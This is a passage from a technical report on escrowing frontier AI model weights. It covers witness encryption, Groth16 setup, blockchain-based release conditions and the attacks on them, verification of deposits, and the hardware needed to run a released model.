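To let the decryptor find the 21, the developer also publishes the key multiplied by a secret factor, here 7, and a copy of the table multiplied by the same factor. The decryptor subtracts the scaled key in the copy, which leaves 7 × 70 × 21, or 89 modulo 101. It also knows the base 7 × 70, or 86. Each column secret lies between 2 and 9, so the sum of three lies between 6 and 27. The decryptor multiplies 86 by each of these 22 values until it finds that 21 gives 89. It then returns to the first table and subtracts 70 × 21 from 69, which leaves the key in hidden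 form. A hash function turns this hidden value into an ordinary encryption key.

An attacker who uses the cheat on the false version gets 63, which hides the key behind two sums, 21 and 24. There are 176 possible pairs of sums instead of 22 single values.

**Factoring the table.** The statement Praxis uses in practice has 391,693 unknowns, so the table has about 77 billion distinct cells and takes up 4,600 GiB. It is redundant in the same way as a school multiplication table. A multiplication table up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million cells, but anyone can fill them in from the row and column headings.

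The mask spoils this structure, because it treats every test separately. Praxis replaces it with polynomials that encode all the tests together, evaluated at one secret point. Two numbers for each row and two for each column then determine the whole table. The developer publishes these in hidden form, and the decryptor multiplies them with a pairing. Nobody ever computes the full table, and the ciphertext shrinks to 0.14 GiB. (An extra term blocks a shortcut that this opens, in which an attacker treats cell (1, 2) differently from cell (2, 1).)

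**Tied copies.** With one table, cheats of rank two still exist. The secret numbers must therefore be so large that the honest search would take years on a laptop. To avoid this, the designers use weighted copies, as Hair and Sahai do. In the false example, suppose one more copy multiplies everything by 55*w*₁ + 33*w*₂ + 6*w*₃. The list (1, 1, 0, 1) gets weight 61 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gets 94. Their errors of −1 and +1, which cancelled before, now add up to −61 + 94 = 33, and no mixture of the two lists cancels in both copies.

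An attacker could still use a different cheat in each copy. Praxis prevents this with ties, which are random terms that disappear only if the tables used in all the copies fit together as if they came from the same lists. With 6,912 copies, an attacker has to guess four secret numbers at once, and the honest search takes about 40 million times less computation.

Some pairs of lists must get the same weight in every copy, because the weights come from 4,608 random formulas, far fewer than the number of unknowns. The difference between two such lists consists of −1s, 0s and 1s, and every formula turns it into zero. Finding small numbers, not all zero, that satisfy a large set of random equations is a lattice problem called Module-SIS (SIS stands for "short integer solution"). Praxis relies on this problem being hard.

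**Shared factors.** The copies increase the ciphertext to 810 GiB. But their tables are nearly identical apart from a scaling factor, so Praxis arranges the copies in a grid of 192 rows and 36 columns. Copies in the same grid row share one set of row headings, and copies in the same grid column share one set of column headings.

| Stage | Ciphertext | Multiplications to encrypt | Multiplications to decrypt |
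|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden table | 4,600 GiB | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Factored table | 0.14 GiB | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Tied copies | 810 GiB | 2.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Shared factors (Praxis) | 7.88 GiB | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10⁹ |

Only the last row describes a scheme with a security theorem. In that scheme, someone with a witness tests about 700 million candidates on average, while the best known guessing attack takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ operations.

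### One ciphertext size for every statement

A more complicated statement would normally need a larger table. Praxis avoids this by encrypting to the checking procedure of another proof system, Groth16. A Groth16 proof is a short proof that a program accepts some input, and checking it takes the same amount of work however long the program runs. The decryptor uses its witness to compute a Groth16 proof, then uses that proof to decrypt. The statement can therefore be a program in an ordinary language such as Rust, and the ciphertext is always 7.88 GiB.

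That is 8.46 GB, or less than 1% of a one-terabyte weight file. A one-gigabit connection transfers it in a little over a minute. According to Tse and colleagues, encryption takes seconds on a laptop with about 12 GB of free memory, and decryption takes seconds with about 5 GB. These times exclude producing the Groth16 proof, which does depend on the statement.

These figures are for 100-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need around 40,000 years. Designers of new systems more often aim for 128 bits, and a developer might well want that margin for a secret that has to last a decade. At the paper's growth rates, moving to 128 bits would make the search about 128 times longer. It would also require a larger, slower pairing group, so decryption might take minutes or perhaps hours. That delay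 seems acceptable because an escrow opens at most once.

### What the proofs cover

Security proofs in this field deserve some suspicion. Several earlier schemes that used pairings came with proofs, and in one of them anyone could calculate the key from the ciphertext without a witness. For Praxis, the main theorem covers any adversary that makes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ group operations and at most 2¹⁰⁰ queries to each hash function. If the adversary guesses which of two messages the developer encrypted with probability ½ + ε, the extractor outputs a witness with probability at least

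2ε − (*Q* + 1)/2¹⁰⁰ − *s*,

where *Q* is the number of group operations and *s* is the chance of solving Module-SIS with the adversary's help. For instance, an adversary that makes 2⁸⁰ operations and guesses right 75% of the time gives the extractor a witness in at least half of all runs, apart from a correction of one in a million and the term *s*.

The proof uses two idealised models. In the generic group model, hidden numbers are represented by random labels, and the adversary can add or pair them only by querying an oracle (unrelated to blockchain oracles). This rules out attacks that would work in every group, but not attacks that exploit the particular group in use. For BN254, the elliptic curve behind Praxis's figures, the best known such attack takes about 2¹⁰³ operations. In the random oracle model, hash functions return perfectly random answers, which real hash functions only imitate.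 Cryptographers accept both models for many systems in everyday use.

The proof alone doesn't quite establish 100 bits of security from the Module-SIS assumption. It turns an adversary that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps into a Module-SIS solver that runs for about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is 23 times as long as the best known attack on the problem is estimated to take. The designers based the parameters on the best known attack, as is common, and they estimate that attacking Praxis through the lattice problem would take about 2¹⁷³ operations.

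Groth16 also assumes that anyone who can produce a valid proof knows a witness. Valid proofs exist even for false statements, but finding them should be infeasible. The 2013 hiding guarantee therefore gives Praxis no protection in this form, and its security depends entirely on extractable security. The step from a Groth16 proof to a witness for the developer's statement is supported only against adversaries that make up to 2⁶⁵ group operations, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰, though nobody has turned that gap into an attack.

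Tse and colleagues also give proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The proofs establish correctness and extraction at the parameters given here, with 256-bit messages, the right length for an escrow's file key. They make a hidden error in the main argument very unlikely. They don't cover other parameters or the running time of the Module-SIS solvers. They also can't show that the formal definitions describe the program a developer would run, so someone still has to check that by reading. The two theorems don't cover Groth16's own security or the translation of its checking procedure into equations, though the designers tested the translation against independent implementations.

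AI did much of this work too. Tse and colleagues supplied the research ideas, and Claude and GPT worked out most of the details and wrote the Lean proofs.

### Whoever keeps the setup secret

Groth16 needs a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can make a valid proof of any statement, even a false one, and so could open every Praxis ciphertext made for that setup. This risk comes entirely from Groth16, since Praxis's own setup involves no secret.

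This would be a serious weakness in an escrow meant to have no key holders. If one company ran the setup, an employee who copied one file could leak the weights, and the same file would open every other escrow built on that setup. A committee of nine with a threshold of six would be much safer.

A multi-party setup spreads the secret among many participants, each of whom adds a random number to the result. The small group from the committee example, with g = 2 and remainders after division by 23, illustrates this.

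1. The first participant picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8.
2. The next picks 5 and publishes 8⁵, which leaves 16.
3. The last picks 2 and publishes 16², which leaves 3.

The final value, 3, equals 2 raised to the power 30 (3 × 5 × 2). Nobody knows this exponent unless all three participants share their numbers, and each participant should delete theirs immediately. A real setup does this for many values and requires all participants to prove that they performed their step correctly. The cryptocurrency Zcash has run public ceremonies of this kind for its Groth16 proofs.

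With 20 participants, all 20 would have to cooperate to leak the secret, because deleting a single number makes it unrecoverable. The participants also can't block a release, since their work is over before the deposit. A committee of 20 key holders can't match this, because the number of holders needed to leak a key and the number needed to block its release always add up to 21. Nobody can verify that a participant deleted its number, but the developer can take part and delete its own, so it doesn't have to trust the other 19.

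The developer could run the setup alone, because the secret numbers are useful only for opening the escrow and the developer already has the weights. It would only have to guard or delete the numbers as carefully as it guards the model. The beneficiary's risk is that the developer publishes a faulty setup with which nobody can produce a working proof. A rehearsal would catch this, in which the developer encrypts a worthless key under the same setup, to a statement the beneficiary can already prove, and the beneficiary decrypts it. As with signature-based encryption, an inspector would still have to watch the real deposit.

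A developer should not borrow an existing setup without asking who ran it. Tse and colleagues calculate their costs with a key from SP1, a system for proving that programs ran correctly, as a stand-in for any Groth16 key. A real escrow that used such a key would depend on at least one of the participants who created the key having been honest.

### Attacks since November

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on Praxis or a more efficient successor. A few weeks without a published attack is weak evidence of security. The February scheme lasted six months, though it had no security proof.

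In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems cryptographers rely on to withstand quantum computers. Many of those problems, including Module-SIS, concern lattices, but that does not mean the algorithm works against Module-SIS, let alone at the sizes Praxis uses. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result.

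If someone found a fast algorithm for Module-SIS, the theorem would no longer guarantee security, although an attack would not follow automatically. In the worst case, attackers could find pairs of lists that the weights do not distinguish and use them to build a cheat of rank two. They would then have to guess only two secret numbers, which would take about 1.7 quadrillion operations, well within the reach of a large data centre. Separately, a sufficiently large quantum computer could break pairings outright.

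*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. This is true of the field, but a repaired version of Praxis would not protect a ciphertext already on the beneficiary's disks.

One way to limit the damage is to split the file key into two halves again, encrypting one half with Praxis and dividing the other among key holders by Shamir's method. Shamir's method doesn't rely on any unproved assumption, so a mathematical breakthrough alone would not open the weights. But the key holders would again be able to block a release.

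## Which statement could prove a cutoff

A developer that wants to do without key holders needs a statement that someone can prove after a cutoff and nobody can prove before it. Praxis accepts almost any program as the statement, but a program can only check the data it receives, for example by verifying a signature or repeating a calculation. A political event, such as a foreign ministry losing access to a model, has no mathematical proof, so the program can only check evidence that somebody has signed. Witness encryption therefore removes the key holders, but a panel, a notary or a group of reporters still decides what has happened.

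### A statement that is already true

Every usable witness exists as a number before the cutoff, whether it is the panel's signature on an agreed sentence or is based on a website or a blockchain. So if an escrow can ever open, the developer has encrypted its key to a true statement, and the 2013 hiding guarantee, which covers only false statements, never applies.

A deliberately useless scheme can satisfy the 2013 definition. Suppose the encryption software publishes the message unencrypted whenever the statement has the form "a valid signature with this key on this sentence exists". Anyone with a signature can read the message, as correctness requires. The scheme also never breaks the hiding rule, because that rule covers only false statements and no statement of this form is false. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security,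 and More* (2026) notes that this gap in the basic definitions is deliberate.

With extractable security, reading the key early is as hard as forging the twelve signatures or getting them from their owners.

### Signatures from named institutions

The simplest statement is "at least twelve of these fifteen keys signed this report". Signature-based encryption already supports this statement without an 8.46 GB ciphertext, so the developer needs a reason to use the more general kind of encryption.

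One reason is that a program is more flexible. It can accept the signature formats that institutions already use. It can also read the fields of a report instead of requiring an exact sentence, so a misplaced comma would not matter. If twelve members sign a certificate that names a successor's new key, the program can accept the successor as a member, which solves the worst practical problem of signature-based encryption.

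The beneficiary chooses which documents the program receives, so it can submit twelve signed reports of a cutoff and leave out the letter in which three members withdrew theirs. A program that checks only signatures can confirm that a document exists, but it cannot rule out an objection, a correction or a cancelled key. A member's old key therefore keeps working after the member hands over to a successor. The program cannot rely on the dates in reports either, because the signers enter them. Thieves with twelve stolen keys could sign sixty daily reports within a minute.

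### Text on an official site

Another candidate is the statement "this official site published this text". In practice, the witness would be an attestation signed by the notaries of an HTTPS session, so everything about the panel's signatures also applies to the notaries' signatures.

Some publishers sign what they publish. The US Government Publishing Office, for example, digitally signs its Federal Register PDFs, and a program could check those signatures directly. But such signatures would not have helped in June 2026, when the government kept its order confidential.

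Email may be more useful. A provider that suspends a customer will probably email them, and most mail systems sign outgoing messages with a key that belongs to the sender's domain. A program could check that a signed message from the provider's domain contained the words "access revoked". But domains replace these keys from time to time, and a program written in 2026 can't include a key created in 2031, so someone would have to vouch for the new key. A company also has little reason to guard a key it no longer uses, and anyone who obtains one can sign a backdated notice.

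### A contract's state on a blockchain

The most ambitious statement is "a blockchain that continues from this checkpoint has finalised a block in which the escrow contract shows 'cutoff confirmed'". A finalised block is one that the network has agreed never to reverse. Unlike a set of signatures, a blockchain also provides evidence that something did not happen. If the blocks between the report and the confirmation contain no objection, nobody objected in time. Blocks also take time to produce, so a program can use them to enforce a waiting period.

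The idea began as a way to delay decryption until a set time. Jia Liu, Tibor Jager and two other cryptographers showed how to encrypt a message so that it can be opened once Bitcoin's chain reaches a given length. Tse and colleagues list this among the applications of witness encryption. Bitcoin's miners compete to find a number that gives the next block a sufficiently small hash, which takes the whole network about ten minutes per block. To lock a message for a week, the sender encrypts it to the statement "a valid chain continues from today's block for another 1,008 blocks". Miners produce these blocks anyway, so the recipient only has to download them to have the witness that decrypts the message.

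In 2017 Goyal and Goyal also used the blockchain as a noticeboard, to give a customer a program that runs only once. The sender scrambles the program so that it needs a separate key for each bit of the input, and locks these keys with witness encryption. The customer publishes an input on the blockchain and waits for a set number of blocks to follow. This stretch of the chain is the witness that unlocks the keys for the published input and no others. An escrow would replace the condition "this input appears in a block" with "this contract shows 'cutoff confirmed'".

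Their scheme needed extractable witness encryption. Stambler's *Achieving Blockchain-Secured Cryptographic Primitives from Signature-Based Witness Encryption* (2025) avoids this requirement by combining encryption to signatures with encryption to the contents of a published commitment. However, whether the secret can be decrypted depends on the state of the next block. For an escrow lasting several years, the developer would have to encrypt the key again for every new block, and would therefore become a key holder. In a June 2025 abstract, Stambler called the construction impractical because validators would have to sign the blockchain's state bit by bit and the method for storing their keys was inefficient.

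*Encryption to the Future*, by Campanelli, David and colleagues, proves that encrypting to whoever a blockchain will select at some far-off date already gives a form of witness encryption. Roughly, this is because a smart contract could award the selection to whoever proves the statement. Encrypting to people the blockchain is about to select needs much weaker tools. To reach the far future with those tools, the paper adds a committee that shares a master key, so an escrow would again depend on key holders. Suegami and Hioki propose contracts under which validators sign a set message once a condition holds, and the signatures decrypt the ciphertext. But the developer would have to know at the deposit which validators will be signing years later.

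Praxis removes this obstacle because its statement can be a program that follows the chain through every change of validators. Developers have already described such programs for other purposes. *The Signal*, an initiative on Ethereum, describes one that uses validators' signed votes to prove a valid transition from one finalised state to another. Recursive proofs, in which each new proof confirms the previous one and adds a few blocks, can compress ten years of history into one short proof. *Guppy* (2026) uses them to show what value a blockchain recorded at a given checkpoint. Its security theorem assumes that the verifier holds the authentic key of the blockchain's committee. The weak point in an escrow is that the ciphertext has to start from the validators in place on the day of encryption.

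### Forging a chain in private

Suppose an attacker has copied the signing keys of twelve panel members. If the attacker posts a false report on the public blockchain, those members will notice and object during the challenge window. So the attacker copies the blockchain to its own machines, adds the false report there, and keeps adding blocks until the window has passed. Nobody objects, because nobody else can see this private fork. The attacker's copy of the contract reaches "cutoff confirmed" while the public contract still shows "closed". The forged chain works as a witness, so the weights leak early, and the leak might never be discovered.

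Ordinary users would reject the fork because they can also see the public chain, but the program inside a ciphertext receives only the chain that the decryptor supplies. The challenge window therefore protects the weights only to the extent that the blocks filling it are costly to forge.

On Bitcoin, the attacker needs computing power. An attacker with 10% of the network's power makes a block every 100 minutes instead of every 10, so 100 blocks take about seven days. The attacker does not have to mine faster than the other 90%. The last column of the table shows the income the attacker gives up by mining in secret, at the current reward of 3.125 bitcoin per block.

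| Blocks in the window | Public network | 10% of its power | 1% of its power | Lost rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 hours | 7 days | 69 days | 313 bitcoin |
| 2,016 | 14 days | 140 days | 3.8 years | 6,300 bitcoin |
| 8,640 | 60 days | 600 days | 16 years | 27,000 bitcoin |

At an assumed $100,000 per bitcoin, forging 100 blocks costs $31 million and forging 8,640 costs $2.7 billion. For weights worth $500 million, the 100-block window is far too short and the 14-day window is barely long enough. The block reward halves about every four years, so the cost may well fall during the life of an escrow.

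These figures assume that the program requires the same difficulty for every block. Bitcoin makes mining easier when blocks arrive slowly, by up to a factor of four after every 2,016 blocks. If the program allowed this, an attacker with 10% of the mining power could fill the 60-day window in about 207 days instead of 600, and even faster by putting false dates in its blocks.

Ethereum can run an escrow contract more easily than Bitcoin, but it uses proof of stake. Its validators lock up coins and sign blocks, and a block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have signed. As *Pikachu* (2022) explains, someone who acquires the keys of former validators can build a fork as long as the real chain, since signing takes almost no time or energy. *STAKESURE* (2024) puts the cost of corruption at zero if former validators once held more than two-thirds of the stake, because they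 have already withdrawn their deposits and the network can no longer fine them.

Ordinary users can defend themselves well by staying up to date. According to *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), a user who learns the state of the chain at regular intervals is not vulnerable to such a fork. Ethereum's users also reject forks that begin too far in the past. A ciphertext has neither defence, because it contains only the checkpoint from the day of encryption. Fines are not a reliable substitute. *Scalable and Adaptively Secure Any-Trust Distributed Key Generation and All-hands Checkpointing* (2023) cites a proof that no system can guarantee punishment for these attacks unless it relies on something outside the blockchain.

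The attacker still has to get the old keys. Goyal and Goyal assume that honest participants delete them, but *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) warns that validators may have a strong incentive to keep them in case they become useful. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) suggests that former members might auction theirs on the dark web because they have nothing left to lose. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) found no recorded case of an attack with old keys. That is only mildly reassuring, because the keys were worth little when up-to-date users would have rejected the fork, whereas an escrow for frontier weights would give attackers a reason to buy them.

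Many programs save work by following Ethereum through a committee of 512 validators and trusting what two-thirds of them sign. This makes the attack easier. The committee changes about every 27 hours, so there would be about 3,200 committees over ten years, and the attacker would need 342 old keys from any one of them. An escrow program should check the votes of all validators instead, even though the proof takes much longer to compute.

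A better remedy is to record the proof-of-stake chain's checkpoints on Bitcoin, as *Pikachu* and *All-hands Checkpointing* both propose. The program can then accept only the earliest validly signed checkpoint. The real Bitcoin chain already contains the honest checkpoint when the attacker buys the old keys, so the attacker has to forge Bitcoin blocks as well.

### A design for a 256-bit key

The following design combines the panel with both blockchains. It assumes that someone runs a service that records Ethereum's checkpoints on Bitcoin.

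1. **Sealing.** The developer encrypts the weights with a 256-bit file key and gives the encrypted file to the beneficiary. It then encrypts the file key to the beneficiary's public key, which produces a sealed message of perhaps a few hundred bytes.
2. **Program.** Both sides agree on the program. It contains the panel's fifteen public keys, the escrow's number, the contract's address and code, and a recent block from each blockchain as a starting point.
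3. **Encryption.** The developer runs Praxis on this program, using a Groth16 setup in which it took part. The result is the 7.88 GiB ciphertext and a wrapping key. According to Tse and colleagues, this key can have any length, so the developer chooses 256 bits, although the protection is still only 100-bit. It encrypts the sealed message with the wrapping key, then deletes the wrapping key and Praxis's random numbers while an inspector watches.
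4. **Cutoff.** Twelve panel members sign a report, and anyone can post it to the contract. The contract changes to "cutoff confirmed" after 60 days unless four members object.
5. **Decryption.** The beneficiary computes a proof from the public records and uses it to recover the wrapping key. That opens the sealed message, which the beneficiary decrypts with its private key to get the file key.

The program accepts the records only if they pass three tests:

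- At least twelve of the fifteen panel keys signed the report.
- Ethereum's chain, followed vote by vote from the starting point, contains a finalised block in which the contract shows "cutoff confirmed".
- Bitcoin's chain contains matching checkpoints, and at least 8,640 blocks' worth of work, at the difficulty of the deposit day, follows the checkpoint that includes the report.

| Failure | Who or what could cause it |
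|---|---|
| False release | Twelve panel members who are bribed or misled |
| Failed release | Four panel members who refuse to sign or who object; validators who keep the report out of the record; a gap in the checkpoints; a rule change that the program can't follow; loss of the beneficiary's private key |
| Early leak | Someone with twelve panel signatures, enough old validator keys and 60 days' worth of Bitcoin mining; someone who has the full secret of the Groth16 setup; someone who breaks Praxis; someone who copied the file key at the developer |

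The first three kinds of early leak also require the beneficiary's private key, so the likely culprit is the beneficiary or an intruder in its systems. But an employee of the developer who copied the file key needs only the encrypted file, and witness encryption doesn't protect against that.

Each test makes an early leak harder but adds a way for a justified release to fail. The most serious of these risks is probably a change to a blockchain's rules. Ethereum replaced mining with staking on 15 September 2022, so a program written in 2021 to follow its miners could no longer have followed the chain after that day. The program would also have become easier to deceive, because the machines that had secured the chain were suddenly underused. A developer that fears rule changes more than private forks could drop both blockchain tests. That would leave only the panel's signatures and a rule for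 successors, with no enforced waiting period.

### What nobody can change afterwards

Once the beneficiary has the ciphertext, the program inside it can't be changed. Issuing a corrected version doesn't help, because the original ciphertext still opens under the old terms.

The list of signers is the most urgent problem. Suppose each of the fifteen members has a 3% chance per year of permanently losing its key, independently of the others. After ten years, the chance that at least twelve keys remain is only 42%, so the escrow would probably be impossible to open. A successor rule fixes this only if the developer wrote it into the program before encrypting and the members use it while twelve of them can still sign.

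The statement's wording is just as rigid. If the program names Fable 5 and the provider replaces it with Fable 5.1, the two sides can amend their contract, but the ciphertext still requires a report about Fable 5. A safer program requires only the escrow's number and the verdict "cut off", and leaves the model's name and the definition of a cutoff to a written mandate for the panel, which the parties can amend later. However, the program then no longer limits what the panel may call a cutoff.

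An expiry date only partly works. The program can reject reports recorded after a certain block, such as the last one of 2031, but it can't stop someone from decrypting in 2035 with a real or forged chain that ends in 2030. Old validator keys also become easier to collect over time, so the ciphertext may be less secure after its expiry date than before.

Cancellation has a similar gap. The contract can have a "cancelled" state that prevents any later confirmation on the public chain, but a private fork can branch off before the cancellation. A confirmation is also permanent, because a single finalised block showing "cutoff confirmed" remains a valid witness after the contract has changed back. With a 14-day window, the June 2026 suspension could have produced such a block on 26 June. A beneficiary that regained access on 1 July could still have used that block to decrypt the weights years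 later.

Anything the parties may want to change has to be kept outside the ciphertext. They could keep the list of panel members in the Ethereum contract and let the developer and the beneficiary change it by signing together. Anyone with both signing keys, including a thief, could then appoint a new panel, on a private fork if necessary, and open the escrow. The other option is again to split half of the file key among nine holders, any six of whom can reconstruct it. Four holders could then permanently cancel the escrow by destroying their shares, even without the beneficiary's consent.

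## From a released key to usable access

Event-conditioned release produces a 32-byte key. To use the model, the beneficiary needs an encrypted file that actually contains working weights, and the machines and staff to run them. The developer will also want nobody else to receive the key.

### Who receives the key

Anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt the weights using a key posted on a public blockchain. The developer should therefore encrypt the file key twice, as in the signature-based design, first to the beneficiary's public key and then to the escrow.

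The small numbers from the committee example show how the two layers work. All results are remainders after division by 23, and the file key is 10.

1. **Beneficiary's keys.** The beneficiary picks the private number 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16.
2. **Inner layer.** The developer picks a random number, 5, and publishes 2⁵, which leaves 9. It calculates a mask, 16⁵, which leaves 6, and multiplies the file key by it. The result, 60, leaves 14.
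3. **Outer layer.** The developer multiplies the 14 by the committee's mask, 12, which leaves 7. It puts the 7 in the escrow.
4. **Release.** After a cutoff the committee reveals the 12. Anyone can now divide 7 by 12 and get 14.
5. **Opening.** The beneficiary raises the published 9 to its private power, 4, which leaves 6. It divides 14 by 6 and gets the file key, 10.

Onlookers can't use the 14 to decrypt the weights without the beneficiary's private key. The committee can therefore respond in public, which leaves a record of who cooperated. Dishonest key holders would also need that private key to leak the weights.

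That private key becomes a weak point. The beneficiary could split it among, for example, five of its own institutions so that any three could reconstruct it, which would protect the key against a fire or theft at one of them. A coup is harder to plan for because the new regime would take over the institutions and the private key with them. The panel's mandate should specify whether a government that took power by force still counts as the beneficiary. The inner layer also doesn't stop the beneficiary from sharing the file key after obtaining it.

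### Whether the file contains the promised model

A beneficiary needs more than the weights. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, describes a signing format that covers weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into pieces for the model) as one unit. If the developer left out the tokenizer, the beneficiary would find out before a crisis.

A valid signature shows only that the developer vouched for the files, which could contain an old model or random numbers. An inspector whom both sides trust can check the contents at the developer's site.

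1. The developer copies the weights from its live service to an isolated machine and encrypts them while the inspector watches.
2. The inspector decrypts the encrypted file on a second machine, runs a set of test tasks, and compares the answers with those of the public service.
3. The developer shows the second machine the random numbers it used to lock the file key. The machine repeats the locking and checks that the result matches the escrow's copy exactly.
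4. The inspector publishes the hash of the encrypted file, so that the beneficiary can check its own copy, and both machines are wiped before anyone leaves.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires full access to its weights, so the test machine has to hold them unencrypted. The inspector should therefore take away only the scores and the hashes.

Test tasks may not reveal sabotage, such as a model that works normally until a certain date. A better check is to confirm that the deposit contains the weights that answer the beneficiary's everyday requests. Servers with isolated hardware can prove which software they started with, but Tinfoil, which offers such hosting, points out that weights usually load afterwards and need their own fingerprint. If the provider served the beneficiary from machines that reported this fingerprint, the inspector could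 compare it with the deposit's.

A cryptographic proof could replace some of the inspector's work by showing, without revealing the data, that the encrypted file decrypts under the locked key to data with an agreed hash. Hashing a terabyte with SHA-256, a common hash function, means processing 15.6 billion blocks of 64 bytes. A proof needs roughly 27,000 small equations for each block, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ in total. If one machine proves 10 million equations per second and costs $3 an hour, proving the hash takes 490 machine-days and costs about $35,000. Proving the decryption as well might double or triple that.

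The developer could also split the file into a million pieces and prove only 500 of them, which the beneficiary picks at random. If 1% of the pieces were wrong, the check would detect an error 99.3% of the time. But if the developer had spoiled only ten pieces, it would detect an error 0.5% of the time, and those ten might be enough to ruin the model.

| Check | What it establishes | Rough computing cost |
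|---|---|---|
| Hash of the encrypted file | Nobody has changed it since the deposit | Under an hour on one computer |
| Inspector's test | It decrypts to a model that works | $1,500 for 16 processors for a day, at $4 an hour each |
| Full proof | It decrypts to data with the agreed hash | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Proof of 500 pieces | Most of it decrypts correctly | Under $100 |

These are estimates from assumed prices and speeds, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, none of the checks looks expensive next to the cost of training a frontier model. The inspector's test is probably the best value, since it is the only one of the four that involves running the model. A proof that the model gave a particular answer would cost far more. A model that uses all of a trillion parameters performs about a trillion multiplications for each piece of text it produces, and at the same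 speed a simple proof of one piece would take more than a day. (Specialised methods for this kind of arithmetic are much faster.)

### Keeping the deposit current

Fable 5.1 was in service by late October 2026, less than five months after the release of Fable 5. If nobody updates the escrowed weights, they may soon be worse than a model that anyone can download.

To avoid repeating the whole procedure for every version, the escrow could hold the private key of a key pair, and the developer could encrypt each new file key with the public key. Adding a model would then require a new encrypted file and an inspection, but no action by the key holders. However, a single leak of the private key would remove the escrow's protection from every model deposited under it, so the developer might want to start a new pair every year or two.

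A developer that expects a cutoff can also quietly skip an update. Releasing the weights over a late upload would be excessive, but a financial penalty for each missed month seems reasonable. The contract should specify which versions must be deposited, because otherwise a developer could deposit every minor model on time and withhold the best one.

The beneficiary may promise to delete the old encrypted file when a new one arrives, but nobody can verify the deletion. After several years, a cutoff could therefore release a series of models.

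### Chips, software and staff

The thirteen processors needed to hold a one-terabyte model would be far too few to serve a government's staff. Suppose 10,000 officials each use 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in an eight-hour day, counting both input and output. The processors must then handle about 69,000 tokens per second. With a trillion parameters in use and two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 trillion operations. If a processor manages 300 trillion useful operations per second, the government needs about 460 of them. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost about $14 million.

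Many large models use only part of their parameters for each token. If the model used a tenth of them, 46 processors would be enough. But AI agents that run overnight could use many times more tokens than the officials do.

The beneficiary should own these machines before any cutoff, because the government that stops access to a model can also stop the sale of chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues. The rule exempts chips for US-headquartered companies. A Brazilian ministry might therefore find it easier to rent from an American cloud company in São Paulo,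 but that company would have to obey a US order to switch the machines off.

The software can be just as hard to replace. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes a package in which a model provider supplies the program that answers requests, along with startup code, certificates and health checks. An escrow deposit should include a similar package built for the beneficiary's chips. If the developer normally serves the model on another make of chip, its code may be useless to the beneficiary.

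A small team could probably run the system, but only if it has used the software before a crisis. The team can practise with a freely available model of similar size, which also puts the machines to use in the meantime.

### What decryption puts out of reach

A decrypted model is an ordinary file, so the developer can't recover a copy made by a contractor, install a security update or block an abusive user. *Reclaiming “Open AI”* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a divide between models that people can download, where the owner often loses control and income, and models behind a provider's interface, where users risk their privacy. A release moves a model from the second group to the first, at least for one government.

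Fable 5's safety filter ran alongside the model, so a deposit would not include it unless the developer added it. Even then, the beneficiary could switch it off. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of one model, a government that received the weights of the public version might get something close to the restricted one.

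### Hardware that keeps the key

A developer can limit copying by releasing the key only to approved machines, so that the beneficiary can use the model but never sees the weights. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest works this way. Its key broker checks evidence that includes a measurement, which is a hash of the software a machine has loaded.

One changed measurement is enough to produce a different decision, according to OPAQUE's Imran Siddique on the Agentic AI Foundation's site. If the beneficiary fixes a security hole in the serving program, the program's hash changes, and the developer has to approve the new version before the machine can get the key again. After a cutoff, the developer's government may forbid that approval, and the beneficiary would have to choose between running unsafe software and losing the model.

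The chip maker may also be able to end access. Model Vault, an encrypted service from the Canadian AI company Cohere, relies on Intel Trust Authority to check its machines, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. If a beneficiary in Canada used the same arrangement for its escrow, an order to Intel could stop the checks. The beneficiary could reduce this risk by storing Intel's certificates and checking the machines locally.

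NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* specifies that the platform operator, which runs the physical machines and the network, should never receive the AI model's keys or unencrypted weights. In an escrow, the platform operator is the beneficiary, so it would depend on someone else for the key even though it owned the building, the chips and the electricity supply.

Having the escrow's own key holders run the broker would be an improvement. Siddique argues that an open format needs independent implementations, and a broker run by nine institutions in nine countries could be one. This broker could accept new software after its own review and keep renewing the authorisation for as long as the cutoff lasted. But the hardware would only partly restrain an uncooperative beneficiary, because a state that physically holds a machine has a good chance of breaking its protection.

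Such hardware may be most useful during the waiting period. The key holders could let approved machines start running the model a few days after a cutoff, and give the beneficiary the file key only if the cutoff lasted 60 days. In June 2026, this would have given a foreign customer a working Fable 5 within the first week, and the machines would have wiped the key when access returned on 1 July. If the chip maker interfered, the beneficiary would only have to wait the ordinary 60 days. The developer would have to accept the risk that the beneficiary might extract the weights during the wait.

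### How US export rules treat the file and the key

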